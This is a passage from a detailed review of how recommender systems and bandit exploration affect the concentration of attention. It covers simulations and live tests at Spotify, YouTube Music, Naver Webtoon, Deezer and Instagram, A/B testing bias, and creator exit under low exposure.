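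They then had five recommenders each choose 5 of 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds. Two were bandits (UCB and Thompson sampling), two were "oracles" (one given the user's exact current interests, the other the exact step sizes), and one picked items at random. Under every system except the random one, both the feed and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five items that gained most from being shown. Interests drifted fastest under the step-size oracle, followed by the interest oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice.

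Better prediction therefore made the narrowing worse, and Jiang and colleagues found that a little exploration could also worsen it. When they added small amounts of random noise to the first oracle's scores, interests drifted faster, because the noise brought up items that the user could come to like even more. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

Adding new items did more to prevent degeneration. In a fixed catalogue, at least one item must be shown infinitely often, so Jiang and colleagues argue that the catalogue has to grow at least in proportion to time to rule out degeneration. In their simulations, UCB prevented degeneration even with slower growth, while Thompson sampling needed five new items per round, one for each slot in the feed. Their UCB always served untried items first, so with five new items per round it could fill every round with items the user had never seen,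 which few listeners would accept.

The simulation has only one user, so it cannot show what happens across an audience. That depends on whether the steps are the same for every user or vary with the match between item and user. If the same songs grow on everybody, all feeds would converge on the same five. If different songs grow on different people, each feed would narrow just as much, but exposure across the audience would stay spread out.

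### Retraining on the system's own recommendations

The other well-known simulations model many users but don't use bandits. They retrain ordinary recommenders on clicks that earlier recommendations produced, without correcting for how those recommendations influenced the clicks.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates communities of 100 users with fixed tastes, with ten new items arriving each round. Each user picked one item per round by weighing personal preference against position in the list. Position n had weight n^(−0.8), so a user would choose the tenth item over the first only if it appealed more than six times as much.

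The study compared six recommenders. One ranked items by popularity, one matched item descriptions to users (content filtering), one used the choices of each user's friends, and one used matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering that summarises each user and item in a few numbers. The other two were benchmarks, one that ordered items at random and an ideal one with access to each user's true preferences.

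Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user and used the Jaccard index to measure how much their picks overlapped. The index is the number of items both users picked divided by the number either picked. After a single round of training, overlap rose slightly above its level under the ideal system and then returned to it. With retraining in every round, overlap rose above the ideal level under every recommender except the random one, and the extra similarity did not benefit users. Users who benefited least from the system tended to be those whose picks had become most like those of the user they were paired with.

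Users can have similar tastes without attention concentrating on a few items. If an audience consists of pairs, and the two people in each pair pick exactly the same songs but share none with any other pair, no song has more than two listeners. In a simulation by Chaney and colleagues, matrix factorisation and content filtering made users about equally alike, but matrix factorisation divided attention among items more unequally. Each user could pick an item only once, which limited every item to 100 picks, so the simulation probably understates how far a song that people replay could pull ahead of others.

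Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) mainly studied concentration across items in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*. They started from a million real ratings of 3,706 movies by 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. In each of 20 rounds, every simulated user chose a movie from a recommended list, and the system added it to that user's history with an estimated rating. The three recommenders were a list of the most popular movies, collaborative filtering based on similar users, and BPR, a method that learns personal rankings from pairs of chosen and unchosen items.

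Under all three, the average popularity of the recommended movies rose from round to round, while the share of the catalogue that appeared on anybody's list fell. BPR began with a fairly wide selection and narrowed most. Mansoury and colleagues give a simple account of the growth. If the recommended movies are more popular than the average rating's movie by an amount θ, and users add K ratings to an existing D, the average popularity in the data rises by

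K × θ / (D + K)

The next set of recommendations starts from this higher average. With a million ratings and about 6,000 new ones per round, each round closes only 0.6% of the difference, so the loop is slow at first. It would run much faster on a new platform with few older ratings.

In the same simulation, women were the smaller group, and men supplied about three quarters of the ratings. Over successive rounds, the genres in women's recorded histories moved towards those of the original, male-dominated population. They also moved further from their starting point than the genres in men's histories did. This resembles the row of the earlier example in which everyone hears more of song A. But the simulated users chose by position alone, whether or not they liked the genre. A real folk fan can ignore a jazz recommendation, and a system that learns from ignored recommendations would correct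 some of this drift.

### The diversity paradox

*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) describes how recommenders can widen each person's choices while concentrating overall demand, because they lead people to products that are new to them but the same for everyone. Later writers have called this the diversity paradox, though the arithmetic of the three songs shows that it need not be a paradox.

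Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, tested this with eight recommenders, none of them a bandit. They simulated two years of purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and of listening by 366 users of Last.fm, a site that records the music people play. For each choice, a user followed the recommender with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently from a mix of popular, familiar and unknown items. They retrained each recommender every month.

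At the end of the two years, demand on Amazon was generally more concentrated the more customers had relied on recommendations. The most extreme case was the SpectralCF method, which raised the Gini coefficient across items from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. The spread of individual customers' purchases changed little or became slightly more even. On Last.fm, individual listening became much more even as adoption rose, while concentration across artists changed little.

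Concentration depended heavily on the recommender's design. On Amazon, SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2 concentrated demand far more than the other five methods. In the accuracy test before the simulation, the lists from the first three covered only 2%, 7% and 4% of the items, while each of the other five covered at least 39%. The most accurate method, SGL, also had the widest coverage, at 71%. So the worst concentration came from systems that were already recommending a small share of the items to everybody, and a platform could have spotted and avoided them before launch without losing accuracy.

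Barlacchi and colleagues also followed each simulation through time. Individual consumption became steadily more uneven at every adoption rate, and from this they conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory. That conclusion seems too strong. The adoption rates they tried include zero, so the trend does not require a recommender. It may come partly from their model of independent choice, which draws 40% of the candidates from a user's own past favourites. Comparing users at the same date across different adoption rates isolates the recommender's effect, and in that comparison the gain remains. A platform that sees its users' habits narrow month by month therefore cannot assume its recommender is the cause.

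A more even listening history may not include more artists. Under SpectralCF on Last.fm, users mostly spread their plays more evenly over artists they already listened to, and the top artists gained almost no new listeners.

### Shoppers and listeners

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) provides the clearest evidence from real customers. For two weeks in August 2013, a large retailer randomly assigned visitors to one of three versions of its Canadian website. About a tenth saw a panel headed "People who viewed this item also viewed", another tenth saw an equivalent panel for purchases, and the rest saw neither. The test covered 1.1 million people and 82,290 products. Both panels used collaborative filtering, without a bandit or deliberate exploration.

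Sales became more concentrated under both panels, and more so under the one based on purchases. Lee and Hosanagar counted sales by subcategory, such as speakers or desktop computers.

| Share of all purchases | No recommendations | Purchase-based panel |
|---|---|---|
| Top subcategory | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Top five subcategories | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Top quarter of subcategories | 81.5% | 84.0% |

The effect was even stronger for individual products. Yet individual shoppers did not clearly buy a narrower range. They explored new parts of the shop, but the same parts as one another. Among those who saw the purchase-based panel, each of the top five subcategories shared customers with about 52 others on average, compared with 36 in the group without recommendations.

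No subcategory came close to taking everything. Most buyers made only one purchase during the two weeks, so there is little data on how varied each person's purchases were. The recommender also learned from the whole website, where about 77% of the visitors in the test saw no panel, so most of its data came from people it had not influenced. The feedback could have been stronger if every visitor had seen the panel for a year.

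Lee and Hosanagar also report that niche products sold more in absolute terms even though they lost market share, because shoppers exposed to the purchase-based panel bought about 5% more overall. Their table makes this doubtful for that panel, unless the two analyses grouped the products differently. The less popular three quarters of subcategories fell from 18.5% of purchases to 16.0%, and a 5% rise in total purchases is too small to offset that drop.

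For music, the largest study is *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020). It used data on about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users in July 2019 and focused on paying subscribers. To measure how varied a person's listening was, the researchers placed every song in a 40-dimensional space where songs that often appear on the same playlists are close together. They then calculated the average similarity between a user's songs and the centre of that user's listening.

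For the vast majority of subscribers, the songs Spotify selected were more alike than the songs they chose themselves. Between July 2018 and July 2019, people whose listening became more varied shifted away from recommendations and towards their own searches and collections. Varied listeners were also up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave the service than equally active listeners with narrow tastes, so Spotify has a commercial reason to care about this narrowing.

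These findings don't establish that recommendations narrow anyone's taste. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that people may turn to a recommended playlist when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want a change. Their category of recommended listening also includes playlists compiled by human editors. And because they measured the range of each listener, their results don't show whether plays were concentrated on a few artists, since people with narrow tastes could all be listening to the same songs or to different ones.

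Anderson and colleagues ran one randomised test, on 540,000 users of Spotify's free version who had opened playlists devoted to particular decades. For each playlist, the system selected 70 to 100 songs from a pool of over 400, choosing either the most popular songs or those closest to the user's taste, and played them in random order. Matching songs to taste increased plays by 26% among users with narrow tastes and by 10% among those with broad ones. Under the popularity rule, everyone drew on the same set of songs, and the other 300 or so got no exposure. If the sets are the same size, personal selection can only spread exposure further or leave it equally concentrated, an implication the researchers did not pursue.

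*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes another experiment at Spotify, which compared personalised podcast recommendations with podcasts popular in the user's demographic group. Both sets of recommendations were meant to increase podcast listening. The researchers found that personalisation could raise engagement while making each user's podcasts more alike and splitting the audience into separate groups. This matches the third row of the three-song table, where each group hears its own favourite, whereas the Canadian shoppers were closer to the fourth.

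### Compared with what, and measured how

Much of the conflict between these results disappears once the comparisons stand side by side.

| Evidence | Compared with | Each user's range | Across the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar, retail test | No recommendations | No clear change | More concentrated |
| Holtz and colleagues, podcast test | Podcasts popular in the user's group | Narrower | Users less alike |
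| Anderson and colleagues, Spotify plays | The same people's own choices | Narrower | Not measured |
| Barlacchi and colleagues, Amazon simulation | Users who ignore the recommender | Little change, or slightly wider | Mostly more concentrated |
| Barlacchi and colleagues, Last.fm simulation | Users who ignore the recommender | More even | Little change |

Personalisation cannot make exposure more concentrated than a bestseller list does. With ten slots per page, no item can get more than a tenth of all impressions, and a list that is the same for everyone gives ten items exactly that share, so exposure is already as unequal as it can be. The same holds for a front page that editors choose for all visitors, even if they pick unusual items. Editors who rotate their choices through the day spread exposure over more items, so a personalised system that draws on a small pool of items could concentrate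 exposure more than they do.

Compared with having no recommender, whether a personalised feed concentrates attention depends on how people would otherwise find things. Shoppers who browse by category or search for a specific product may already spread their choices widely over the catalogue, and a panel that can recommend only products with a purchase history then steers them towards the same items. A similar panel may spread out the choices of listeners who would otherwise have played this week's chart.

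The type of recommender matters as well. Lee and Hosanagar cite a simulation by Wu and others in which collaborative filtering reduced the diversity of demand while content filtering increased it. A content filter relies on product descriptions, so it can recommend a product that nobody has bought. But the firm that ran the retail test told Lee and Hosanagar that only two of several hundred companies used content filtering, so their result probably applies to most online shops of that period.

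The Gini coefficient can give opposite impressions of the same person's purchases, depending on which items it covers. Suppose a customer has bought four different products, once each, from a shop that sells 1,000. Lee and Hosanagar compute an individual's coefficient over everything on sale, which gives 0.996, almost complete inequality. Barlacchi and colleagues compute it only over what the customer has bought, which gives zero, complete equality. By the second method, a listener who plays one song all year and a listener who plays a thousand songs once each both score zero.

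Overlap between users has a similar problem, because it rises when people consume more. If two people each pick 20 artists at random from 1,000, they will share 0.4 of an artist on average, about 1% of the artists that either has heard. If they each pick 100, they will share ten on average, or about 5%, even though their choices are still random. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) finds that people who took up Spotify listened to more music, which by itself makes listeners more alike. After adjusting for this, the study finds that their listening became less similar. The effect grew over time and was stronger among heavy users.

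Only Jiang and colleagues tested bandits, and only on one simulated user, so the size of these effects in a bandit-driven feed is uncertain. Pooling data across users would also make feeds more alike in a contextual bandit. But the retail panels could not recommend products that lacked a history, whereas a bandit that explores can create one by showing the product to a few people. Whether this helps the product depends on who sees it. If 80% of an audience are jazz fans and the system tries song C, the folk fans' favourite, on a random sample, the song's click rate will be about 3.3%, less than half of song A's. The trial will show that folk fans like C best only if the sample includes enough of them and the system keeps their responses separate.

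## What live platforms found when they changed how new items are tried

A platform that wants to give new items a better trial can change its ranking formula, its training data, the initial estimates its algorithm starts from, or the number of slots it reserves for new items. Companies have tested all four on live users.

### Six changes at YouTube Music

*Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, which tested six changes one at a time on the YouTube Music homepage and then a combination of two. Each test reached millions of daily visitors. The single-change tests ran for two weeks and the combination ran for one.

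The homepage's ranker is a neural network, not a textbook bandit. It predicts how likely a user is to click on each song, album or playlist, along with other responses such as listening time, and it retrains continuously on the past four weeks of impressions. Because it learns from many items at once and keeps changing, the lock-in odds worked out for items A and B don't apply to it. But like greedy learning, it gets data only on the items it shows. Listeners often replay music they know, so the ranker scores familiar tracks highly and rarely shows new songs, which leaves it with little data on them.

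The table gives the change in each measure relative to the unmodified homepage. A new release is at most seven days old, and unfamiliar music is music the user has never engaged with. A dash means the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Change | New releases, 1-day | New releases, 7-day | Unfamiliar music | Artist diversity | Homepage engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boost for recent releases | – | – | – | – | −0.28% |
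| Mix of release ages on the page | – | – | – | −1.17% | – |
| More training weight on recent days | – | – | +0.91% | −0.27% | – |
| Correction for position | – | −3.39% | +4.70% | +0.79% | – |
| Uncertainty estimate, computed but not used | +5.32% | +1.87% | – | – | – |
| Boost for uncertain items | +7.75% | +3.30% | – | −0.95% | – |
| More training weight on uncertain items | +4.33% | – | −1.46% | +0.17% | −0.40% |
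| Position correction plus uncertainty weights | – | −3.41% | +2.92% | +0.90% | −0.43% |

With this many comparisons, one or two would probably pass the test by chance, so the smallest effects deserve little trust. (For the last row's effect on unfamiliar music, the paper's discussion gives 1.85% instead of 2.92%.)

### Why the boost for recent releases faded

The simplest change multiplied the score of every recent release by a fixed factor. Impressions of new releases jumped in the first days, then fell sharply back to roughly their usual level. Over the two weeks, engagement with new releases did not measurably change.

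Ranganathan and colleagues give two reasons. First, the homepage has rules that demote overexposed items, and these react within days to impressions that bring no clicks. Second, retraining corrects the ranker's predictions, though more slowly. Suppose the ranker predicts a click rate of 5% for a new song and 5.5% for a familiar one. A 20% boost raises the new song's score to 6%, so it replaces the familiar song on the page. If users click on it only 4% of the time, retraining lowers the prediction towards 4%. Once the prediction reaches 4%, the boosted score is 4.8%, which is below 5.5%, so the familiar song returns.

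In this example, the boost worked as exploration should, because the platform tried a song, learned that it was weaker and stopped showing it. A song with a true click rate of 6% would have kept its place. The averages in the table show that a fixed boost is a poor way to guarantee exposure for new releases as a group, but they don't show whether a few strong songs gained from it.

Retraining may also explain less of the fade than Ranganathan and colleagues suggest. The boost did not change the ranker, so the boosted and control groups apparently shared it. If so, lower predictions for new releases would have held those releases back in both groups and left much of the difference between the groups in place. The demotion rules are a more likely cause, if they respond to what each user has already seen.

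### Old songs and new songs need different help

Items in the top slot get extra clicks because of their position, so a ranker trained on raw clicks overrates the items that earlier rankers put there. To correct this, Ranganathan and colleagues added a small side network that estimated the effect of position and device during training, and left it out when ranking. This moved more impressions away from popular items than any other single change. The least popular fifth of items gained 9.2% in impressions, and engagement with unfamiliar music rose by 4.70%.

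New releases lost out because many had benefited from the same bias through their artists' popularity. Removing that bias from old data also adds no information about a song that nobody has heard. The correction flattened the predicted click rates too, and engineers had to retune later stages of the system to handle the new scores.

The boost for uncertain items is the closest of the six to a bandit. An extra output layer estimates the uncertainty in each predicted click rate, and the system raises an item's score in proportion, much as UCB does. This produced the largest gains for new releases without a measurable loss of homepage engagement. It did not help unfamiliar older music, because the estimated uncertainty was highest for items with no history, and most of these were new releases. Artist diversity fell even though new songs got more exposure.

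Exploration may account for only part of that gain. When Ranganathan and colleagues added the uncertainty layer but ignored its output, 1-day engagement with new releases still rose by 5.32%. They cannot fully explain the rise, though training the extra layer may have changed the rest of the network. Using the layer's output added only about 2.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Using the same uncertainty estimates to weight the training data helped songs mainly on their release day, and it reduced engagement with unfamiliar music. Combining this weighting with the position correction shifted even more exposure away from popular items but did not clearly help new releases.

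### Starting beliefs decide who goes first

Thompson sampling usually starts each item with a flat distribution over click rates, which has a mean of 50%. If the current leader has a well-established click rate of 5%, a new item's first draw is higher 95% of the time.

Zhao (2026), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, argues that this wastes impressions on weak items, particularly when the system updates its beliefs only in batches. Zhao, who works at the gaming platform Roblox, sets the starting distribution so that a new item beats the leader with a chosen probability. Starting from Beta(1, 45), for example, would reduce that probability from 95% to 10%. In a live test on a system that picks thumbnail images for millions of users, this change increased the share of impressions that led to a qualifying play and reduced the number that went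 to poor thumbnails.

A flat start has the advantage that all newcomers begin level. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, tested starting beliefs that differ between items. Their platform, Naver Webtoon, publishes online comics and shows users other readers' comments to interest them in new titles. Another system first chose 50 titles, and Thompson sampling then picked ten of the comments on them for each user. The Thompson sampling algorithm kept separate records for eight groups of users, defined by gender and age.

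The test ran for four weeks from March 7, 2026, with about 595,000 users in each of three groups. For one group, the algorithm started with the same estimated click rate for every comment. For the other two, the language model GPT-4.1 set the starting estimate based on each comment's text. The "Gender Prior" adjusted this estimate for how men or women might respond to the comment's wording. The "Content Prior" raised it for comments that expressed what was distinctive about the title.

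Each estimate counted as 40 imaginary impressions, like the pseudo-observations in greedy learning, except that each comment had its own estimate. If the language model scores one comment at 30% and another at 10%, their starting distributions are Beta(13, 29) and Beta(5, 37). The second comment then has the higher draw only about 1.4% of the time, compared with 50% under flat beliefs. The language model's estimates therefore largely determine which comments get the first impressions, before any reader has responded.

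Real clicks and impressions change that starting belief slowly. At the test's average click rate of about 1.8%, the first comment would need around 80 impressions before its expected click rate fell to the second comment's starting level, but the median comment had only 12 impressions a week. The system also used only the last seven days of clicks and impressions, while the imaginary impressions never expired. As a result, for a comment with 12 impressions a week, the starting belief keeps about 77% of the weight indefinitely. Lee, Kang and colleagues chose a strength of 40 to make the effect visible, not because it was the best setting.

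| Starting belief | Click rate | Change from flat, all impressions | Change, comments with 10–49 earlier impressions | Change, comments with 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.819% | | | |
| Gender Prior | 1.846% | +1.48% (could be chance) | +9.51% | +3.07% |
| Content Prior | 1.716% | −5.68% | +7.76% | −4.16% |

Both sets of written beliefs did best on comments with a short history, but neither made a clear difference for comments with fewer than ten earlier impressions. These comparisons by history are weaker evidence than the overall figures, because the starting beliefs influenced which comments reached ten or 200 impressions. Overall, the Gender Prior had no clear effect on clicks and the Content Prior reduced them. Users who clicked under the Content Prior may have been slightly more likely to read the comic, but that result was borderline.

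In an appendix, Lee, Kang and colleagues report how impressions were divided among the comments on each title. Under both written beliefs, the system showed fewer different comments than under flat beliefs, and the HHI and the top comment's share were higher. This concentration came from a forecast, not from lucky early clicks or a proven advantage in click rate. With the Content Prior, the platform also got fewer clicks.

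### Slots reserved for new videos

The most direct way to try new items is to reserve space for them. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of this on a short-video platform with billions of users. The treated group's feed had slots that only new or little-watched videos could fill. Once a video had drawn a set number of positive responses, it "graduated" and had to compete without help. The researchers counted only responses after graduation, so the reserved slots could not inflate the results directly.

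| Positive responses after graduation | Period | Change in the number of videos that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

A short trial was therefore enough to launch videos that later did well without help, including some very large hits. The theory of lucky starts predicts this result if the old system had been overlooking good videos. The difference also grew over time because creators in the treated group made more videos that succeeded.

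However, exploration did not make success more equal. Among videos with at least 10,000 responses, the distribution had almost the same shape with and without the reserved slots, but about 50% more videos reached each level with them. Total viewing is very unlikely to have grown by half, so much of the attention presumably came from older videos.

Su and colleagues argue that users benefit as well, but the evidence for this is less direct. In a separate four-week test, they hid a random share of all videos from each user. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and it fell further when they hid more videos. They infer that making more videos discoverable would raise satisfaction. However, the test only removed videos, and they accept that the benefit of adding them may level off.

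They also tried a form of Thompson sampling based on the ranker's uncertainty about each video. The number of videos that passed 100 or 1,000 responses within a week rose by only 5% to 6%, far less than with the reserved slots. But satisfied daily users increased over a six-week test, so this milder exploration did not visibly harm users in the short term.

### New advertisements and new albums

New ads have their own cold-start problem because advertisers may withdraw an ad that does badly in its first days. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Cold Start to Improve Market Thickness on Online Advertising Platforms*, worked with a large video platform where ads compete for impressions in an auction. Their algorithm added a "shadow bid" to a new ad's real bid, so the ad won more often but the advertiser did not pay the added amount. The system also entered 15 randomly chosen new ads in each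 auction. The goal was for each new ad to produce ten conversions, such as purchases or app downloads, within three days.

In an eight-day test in May 2020, the share of new ads that reached the goal rose from 2.7% to 4.4%, an increase of 62%. Revenue fell by 0.7% in the short term. Over the next three months, the treated ads stayed active 3% longer than the others and had 11% higher click rates. Ye and colleagues estimate that long-term revenue would rise by at least 5.35%, but this figure comes from a simulation that assumes advertisers don't change their behaviour.

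More than 95% of new ads still missed the goal, but exposure among new ads became less concentrated. Their HHI, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, was about 0.0024 with the algorithm and 0.0038 without it. A few very large ads could account for much of that difference.

Deezer's experience suggests that a good first prediction can matter more than exploration. Its homepage has a row of 12 recommended new albums. Until 2023, except for releases by artists the user already followed closely, these albums came from lists that editors chose for each genre once a week. *Let's Get It Started* (Briand, Bontempelli and colleagues, 2024) describes how Deezer replaced the lists with a neural network that uses an album's label, artist and any early listening data to predict who will like it, and updates its predictions every four hours. The number of different albums displayed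 each week tripled, and the click rate rose by 6%.

The number of albums that got any clicks rose by only 50%, so the share of displayed albums with at least one click must have halved. Many of the added albums were shown to users but never clicked.

Briand and colleagues then added Thompson sampling on top of the predictions. The albums changed with each page refresh, but neither clicks nor exposure improved further. The researchers suggest this was because releases by favourite artists filled the most visible slots, so the bandit could fill only the less visible ones, and because albums left the pool after seven days, perhaps before the algorithm had learned enough.

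Bandits had done better in Deezer's 2020 test on playlists, but the baseline there was much easier to beat than a personalised prediction refreshed six times a day. In *Carousel Personalization in Music Streaming Apps with Contextual Bandits*, the baseline picked 12 playlists at random from 100 that Deezer had preselected for each type of user.

A ranker also cannot help items that never reach it. Large platforms first select a few hundred candidates from the catalogue and then rank those. *PinEqualizer* (2026) describes how engineers at Pinterest, an image-sharing site, began with candidate selection. They made sure that enough fresh content reached the ranker, and this brought significant gains even while the ranker still handled new content poorly. The YouTube Music tests left candidate selection unchanged, so they could not help songs that were left out at that step.

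### Small audiences first

Some platforms try new items in stages. Instagram used to rank recommended reels, its short videos, mainly by how an account's followers responded, and its *Helping Creators Find New Audiences* acknowledges that the accounts with the most followers often reached the most people. In April 2024 Instagram announced a different system, which *Helping creators of all sizes break through* (2025) reports is now fully in place. Instagram first recommends each reel to a small audience of non-followers who seem likely to enjoy it. The best performers at each stage then go to a larger audience. At Pinterest, the system that *MESH* (2026) describes similarly moves a new item out of the cold-start group once it has drawn enough engagement.

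Instagram does not publish the sizes of these audiences or the standard a reel must meet. *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) illustrates the method with audiences of 100, 500 and 2,500 people. Suppose items A and B go through the first two stages and must reach a click rate of 5% at each. A, whose true rate is exactly 5%, passes the first stage 56% of the time and both stages 30% of the time. For B, whose true rate is 4%, the chances are 37% and 6%. A is therefore about five times as likely as B to pass both stages, but it still drops out 70% of the time. If the platform gives no second trial, A's exclusion is as permanent as it would be under greedy learning.

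Instagram tells creators, "Recommendations make it more difficult to predict the reach of every post," and advises them to post regularly. Posting more often gives a creator more chances to reach a large audience, although the odds for each reel stay the same.

Choosing the first audience by predicted interest helps songs like song C, the folk fans' favourite that does badly with a random sample of mostly jazz fans. This approach works only if the platform can predict from the song itself who might like it.

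Trials also use viewers' time, which does not grow with the number of new items. Zou and Xu, who make videos professionally, wrote in response to a wave of AI-generated explainer videos in autumn 2026. In their toy model, 5% of new videos are good and the total number of trial views is fixed. If three times as many new videos arrive and none of the extra ones are good, the third stage still consists almost entirely of good videos. With ten times as many, the good share of that stage falls to about 12%, because each video gets too few trial views to separate quality from luck. Zou and Xu chose the model's parameters for illustration, so the number of new videos at which a real platform's trials would become unreliable is unknown.

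### When both groups learn from the same data

Ordinary A/B tests can miss the benefit of exploration altogether. They assign users at random to two algorithms and compare the results, but both algorithms usually learn from one shared pool of data. If the exploring group discovers a good song, the other group's algorithm also learns from those clicks and starts recommending the song without having tried it on its own users.

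Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, and found signs of it in a large live test. The platform promoted recently published content in some countries and not in others. Among the countries without the promotion, people engaged more with the promoted content where they had previously consumed much the same content as people in the countries with it.

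The bias can make the worse algorithm win. Suppose a platform gives A and B 100 trial impressions each, then splits a million impressions equally between greedy learning and epsilon-greedy with ε at 10%. If a single algorithm served all million impressions, greedy learning would lose about 2,800 clicks on average, because it locks onto B in 28% of cases, and epsilon-greedy would lose a little over 500. But in the shared test, epsilon-greedy's random trials soon correct the estimates for both groups, and both settle on A. The epsilon-greedy group still gives B 5% of its 500,000 impressions, which loses 250 clicks, while the greedy group loses almost none. The test therefore favours greedy learning, although adopting it would lose the platform about five times as many clicks as adopting epsilon-greedy.

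Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that this pattern is general. When greedy learning shares data with UCB or a standard epsilon-greedy rule, its regret stays below a constant instead of growing in proportion to time, as it would alone, and the test wrongly ranks it above the other algorithm. If the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, the test still identifies the better one, so sharing data biases platforms towards too little exploration.

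Li, Wang and Wang also propose a check that fits how companies already launch changes. The platform gradually gives more traffic to the algorithm that appears to have won the test and watches the average result across all users. If that average falls, that algorithm is probably the wrong choice, because the platform is losing the exploration it depended on.

A cleaner test would keep each algorithm's data separate, but every way of doing so has a drawback. If each algorithm learns only from its own users, both have less data, which hurts the one with fewer users more. Assigning whole countries or clusters of similar users to one algorithm reduces the leakage of data between algorithms, but some remains wherever tastes overlap. Su and colleagues split the videos as well as the users, so each group of users could see only its own group of videos. Ye and colleagues did the same with ads. In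 their simulations, splitting only the users understated the algorithm's effect by up to 40%, while splitting only the ads overstated it by up to 120% because the treated ads took impressions from the untreated ones.

Splitting the catalogue for a test leaves everyone in the test with fewer items to choose from. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports a two-month trial that measured the effect of this without changing the algorithm. Viewers who could see new posts from only 10% of creators engaged less with new content than those who could see new posts from 70%. The number of brief views barely changed, but people watched fewer posts to the end.

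Small tests can also understate a bandit's value, because a bandit learns slowly from little traffic. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a test in which Thompson sampling chose the thumbnails for short videos. A measure of satisfied engagement rose by 3.23%, and the gains grew during the test as the algorithm moved from exploring to using what it had learned. Results improved again after the full launch, when the algorithm learned from every user's clicks.

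The YouTube Music tests have the same limitation, because a ranker that large cannot train on one test group's data alone. What it learned about new songs from the boost for uncertain items was also available to the control group, so the 7.75% gain leaves out much of the value of the data from the extra exposure.

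## What low exposure does to creators, sellers and future supply

Standard bandit theory assumes that items stay available, with the same click rate, however long they go unshown. An exploring algorithm can recover from item A's bad start only if this holds, but a real seller may give up before the algorithm shows their item again. In a large catalogue, epsilon-greedy may give a trailing item 15 out of a million impressions, which bring less than one click on average at a click rate of 5%. If creators can leave, the current allocation of impressions also determines which items the platform can show later.

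### Three creators and 210 users

To illustrate the problem, De Pasquale and colleagues describe a platform that recommends one creator to each user. Each creator has a relevance score for each group of users.

| | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group 2 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Group 3 (10 users) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the platform gives every user their favourite, Creator 1 gets 200/210 of the exposure (95%), Creator 2 gets 10/210 (4.8%) and Creator 3 gets none. A creator with exposure share E then stays with probability

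1 / (1 + e^(−100(E − 0.1)))

A creator with a 10% share of exposure has an even chance of staying, and that chance changes steeply above or below 10%. Creator 1 is safe, but Creator 2 has only about a 0.5% chance of staying and Creator 3 less than 0.01%. Once both have left, only Creator 1 can be recommended to group 3, and the group's relevance score drops from 0.9 to 0.2.

The platform could guarantee every creator a minimum share of exposure. At 12%, Creators 2 and 3 would each need about 25 users and have an 88% chance of staying. Creator 2 already has the ten users in group 3, so the platform would add about 15 from group 2, who would lose 0.5 each. No group values Creator 3's content, so all 25 of its users would lose 0.9 each. Promoting Creator 3 would therefore cause three quarters of the total loss.

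A minimum based on relevance avoids most of this waste. Creator 2's scores add up to 59 over all 210 users and Creator 3's to 1, so a rule that guarantees Creator 2 about 25 users guarantees Creator 3 less than half a user.

| Policy | Relevance for group 3 | Total over all users |
|---|---|---|
| Favourites for everyone, before anyone leaves | 0.9 | 189 |
| Favourites for everyone, after Creators 2 and 3 leave | 0.2 | 182 |
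| Flat minimum of 12%, if all creators stay | 0.9 | 159 |
| Relevance-based minimum, if Creators 1 and 2 stay | 0.9 | 181 |

De Pasquale and colleagues describe the flat minimum as a large long-term gain for group 3 and a modest loss for the other two groups. But those two groups have twenty times as many users, and in total users would do better if the platform let both creators leave. Even with the relevance-based minimum, the borrowed users in group 2 lose slightly more than group 3 gains. The case for keeping Creator 2 therefore rests on fairness to a small group, or on benefits that the example leaves out. De Pasquale and colleagues mention that creators with enough support may improve, and that an unpopular creator may be the only one who represents some viewpoint.

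### A bandit with exposure thresholds

In the three-creator example, the platform already knows every user's tastes. *Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems* (Ben-Porat and Torkan, 2023) studies a contextual bandit that has to learn users' tastes while creators may leave. Time is divided into phases of τ rounds, such as a month. Creator a needs at least δₐ impressions in every phase to cover the cost of making new content, and any creator who gets too few leaves permanently at the end of the phase. The platform knows the thresholds but not how common each type of user is or how much each type likes each creator.

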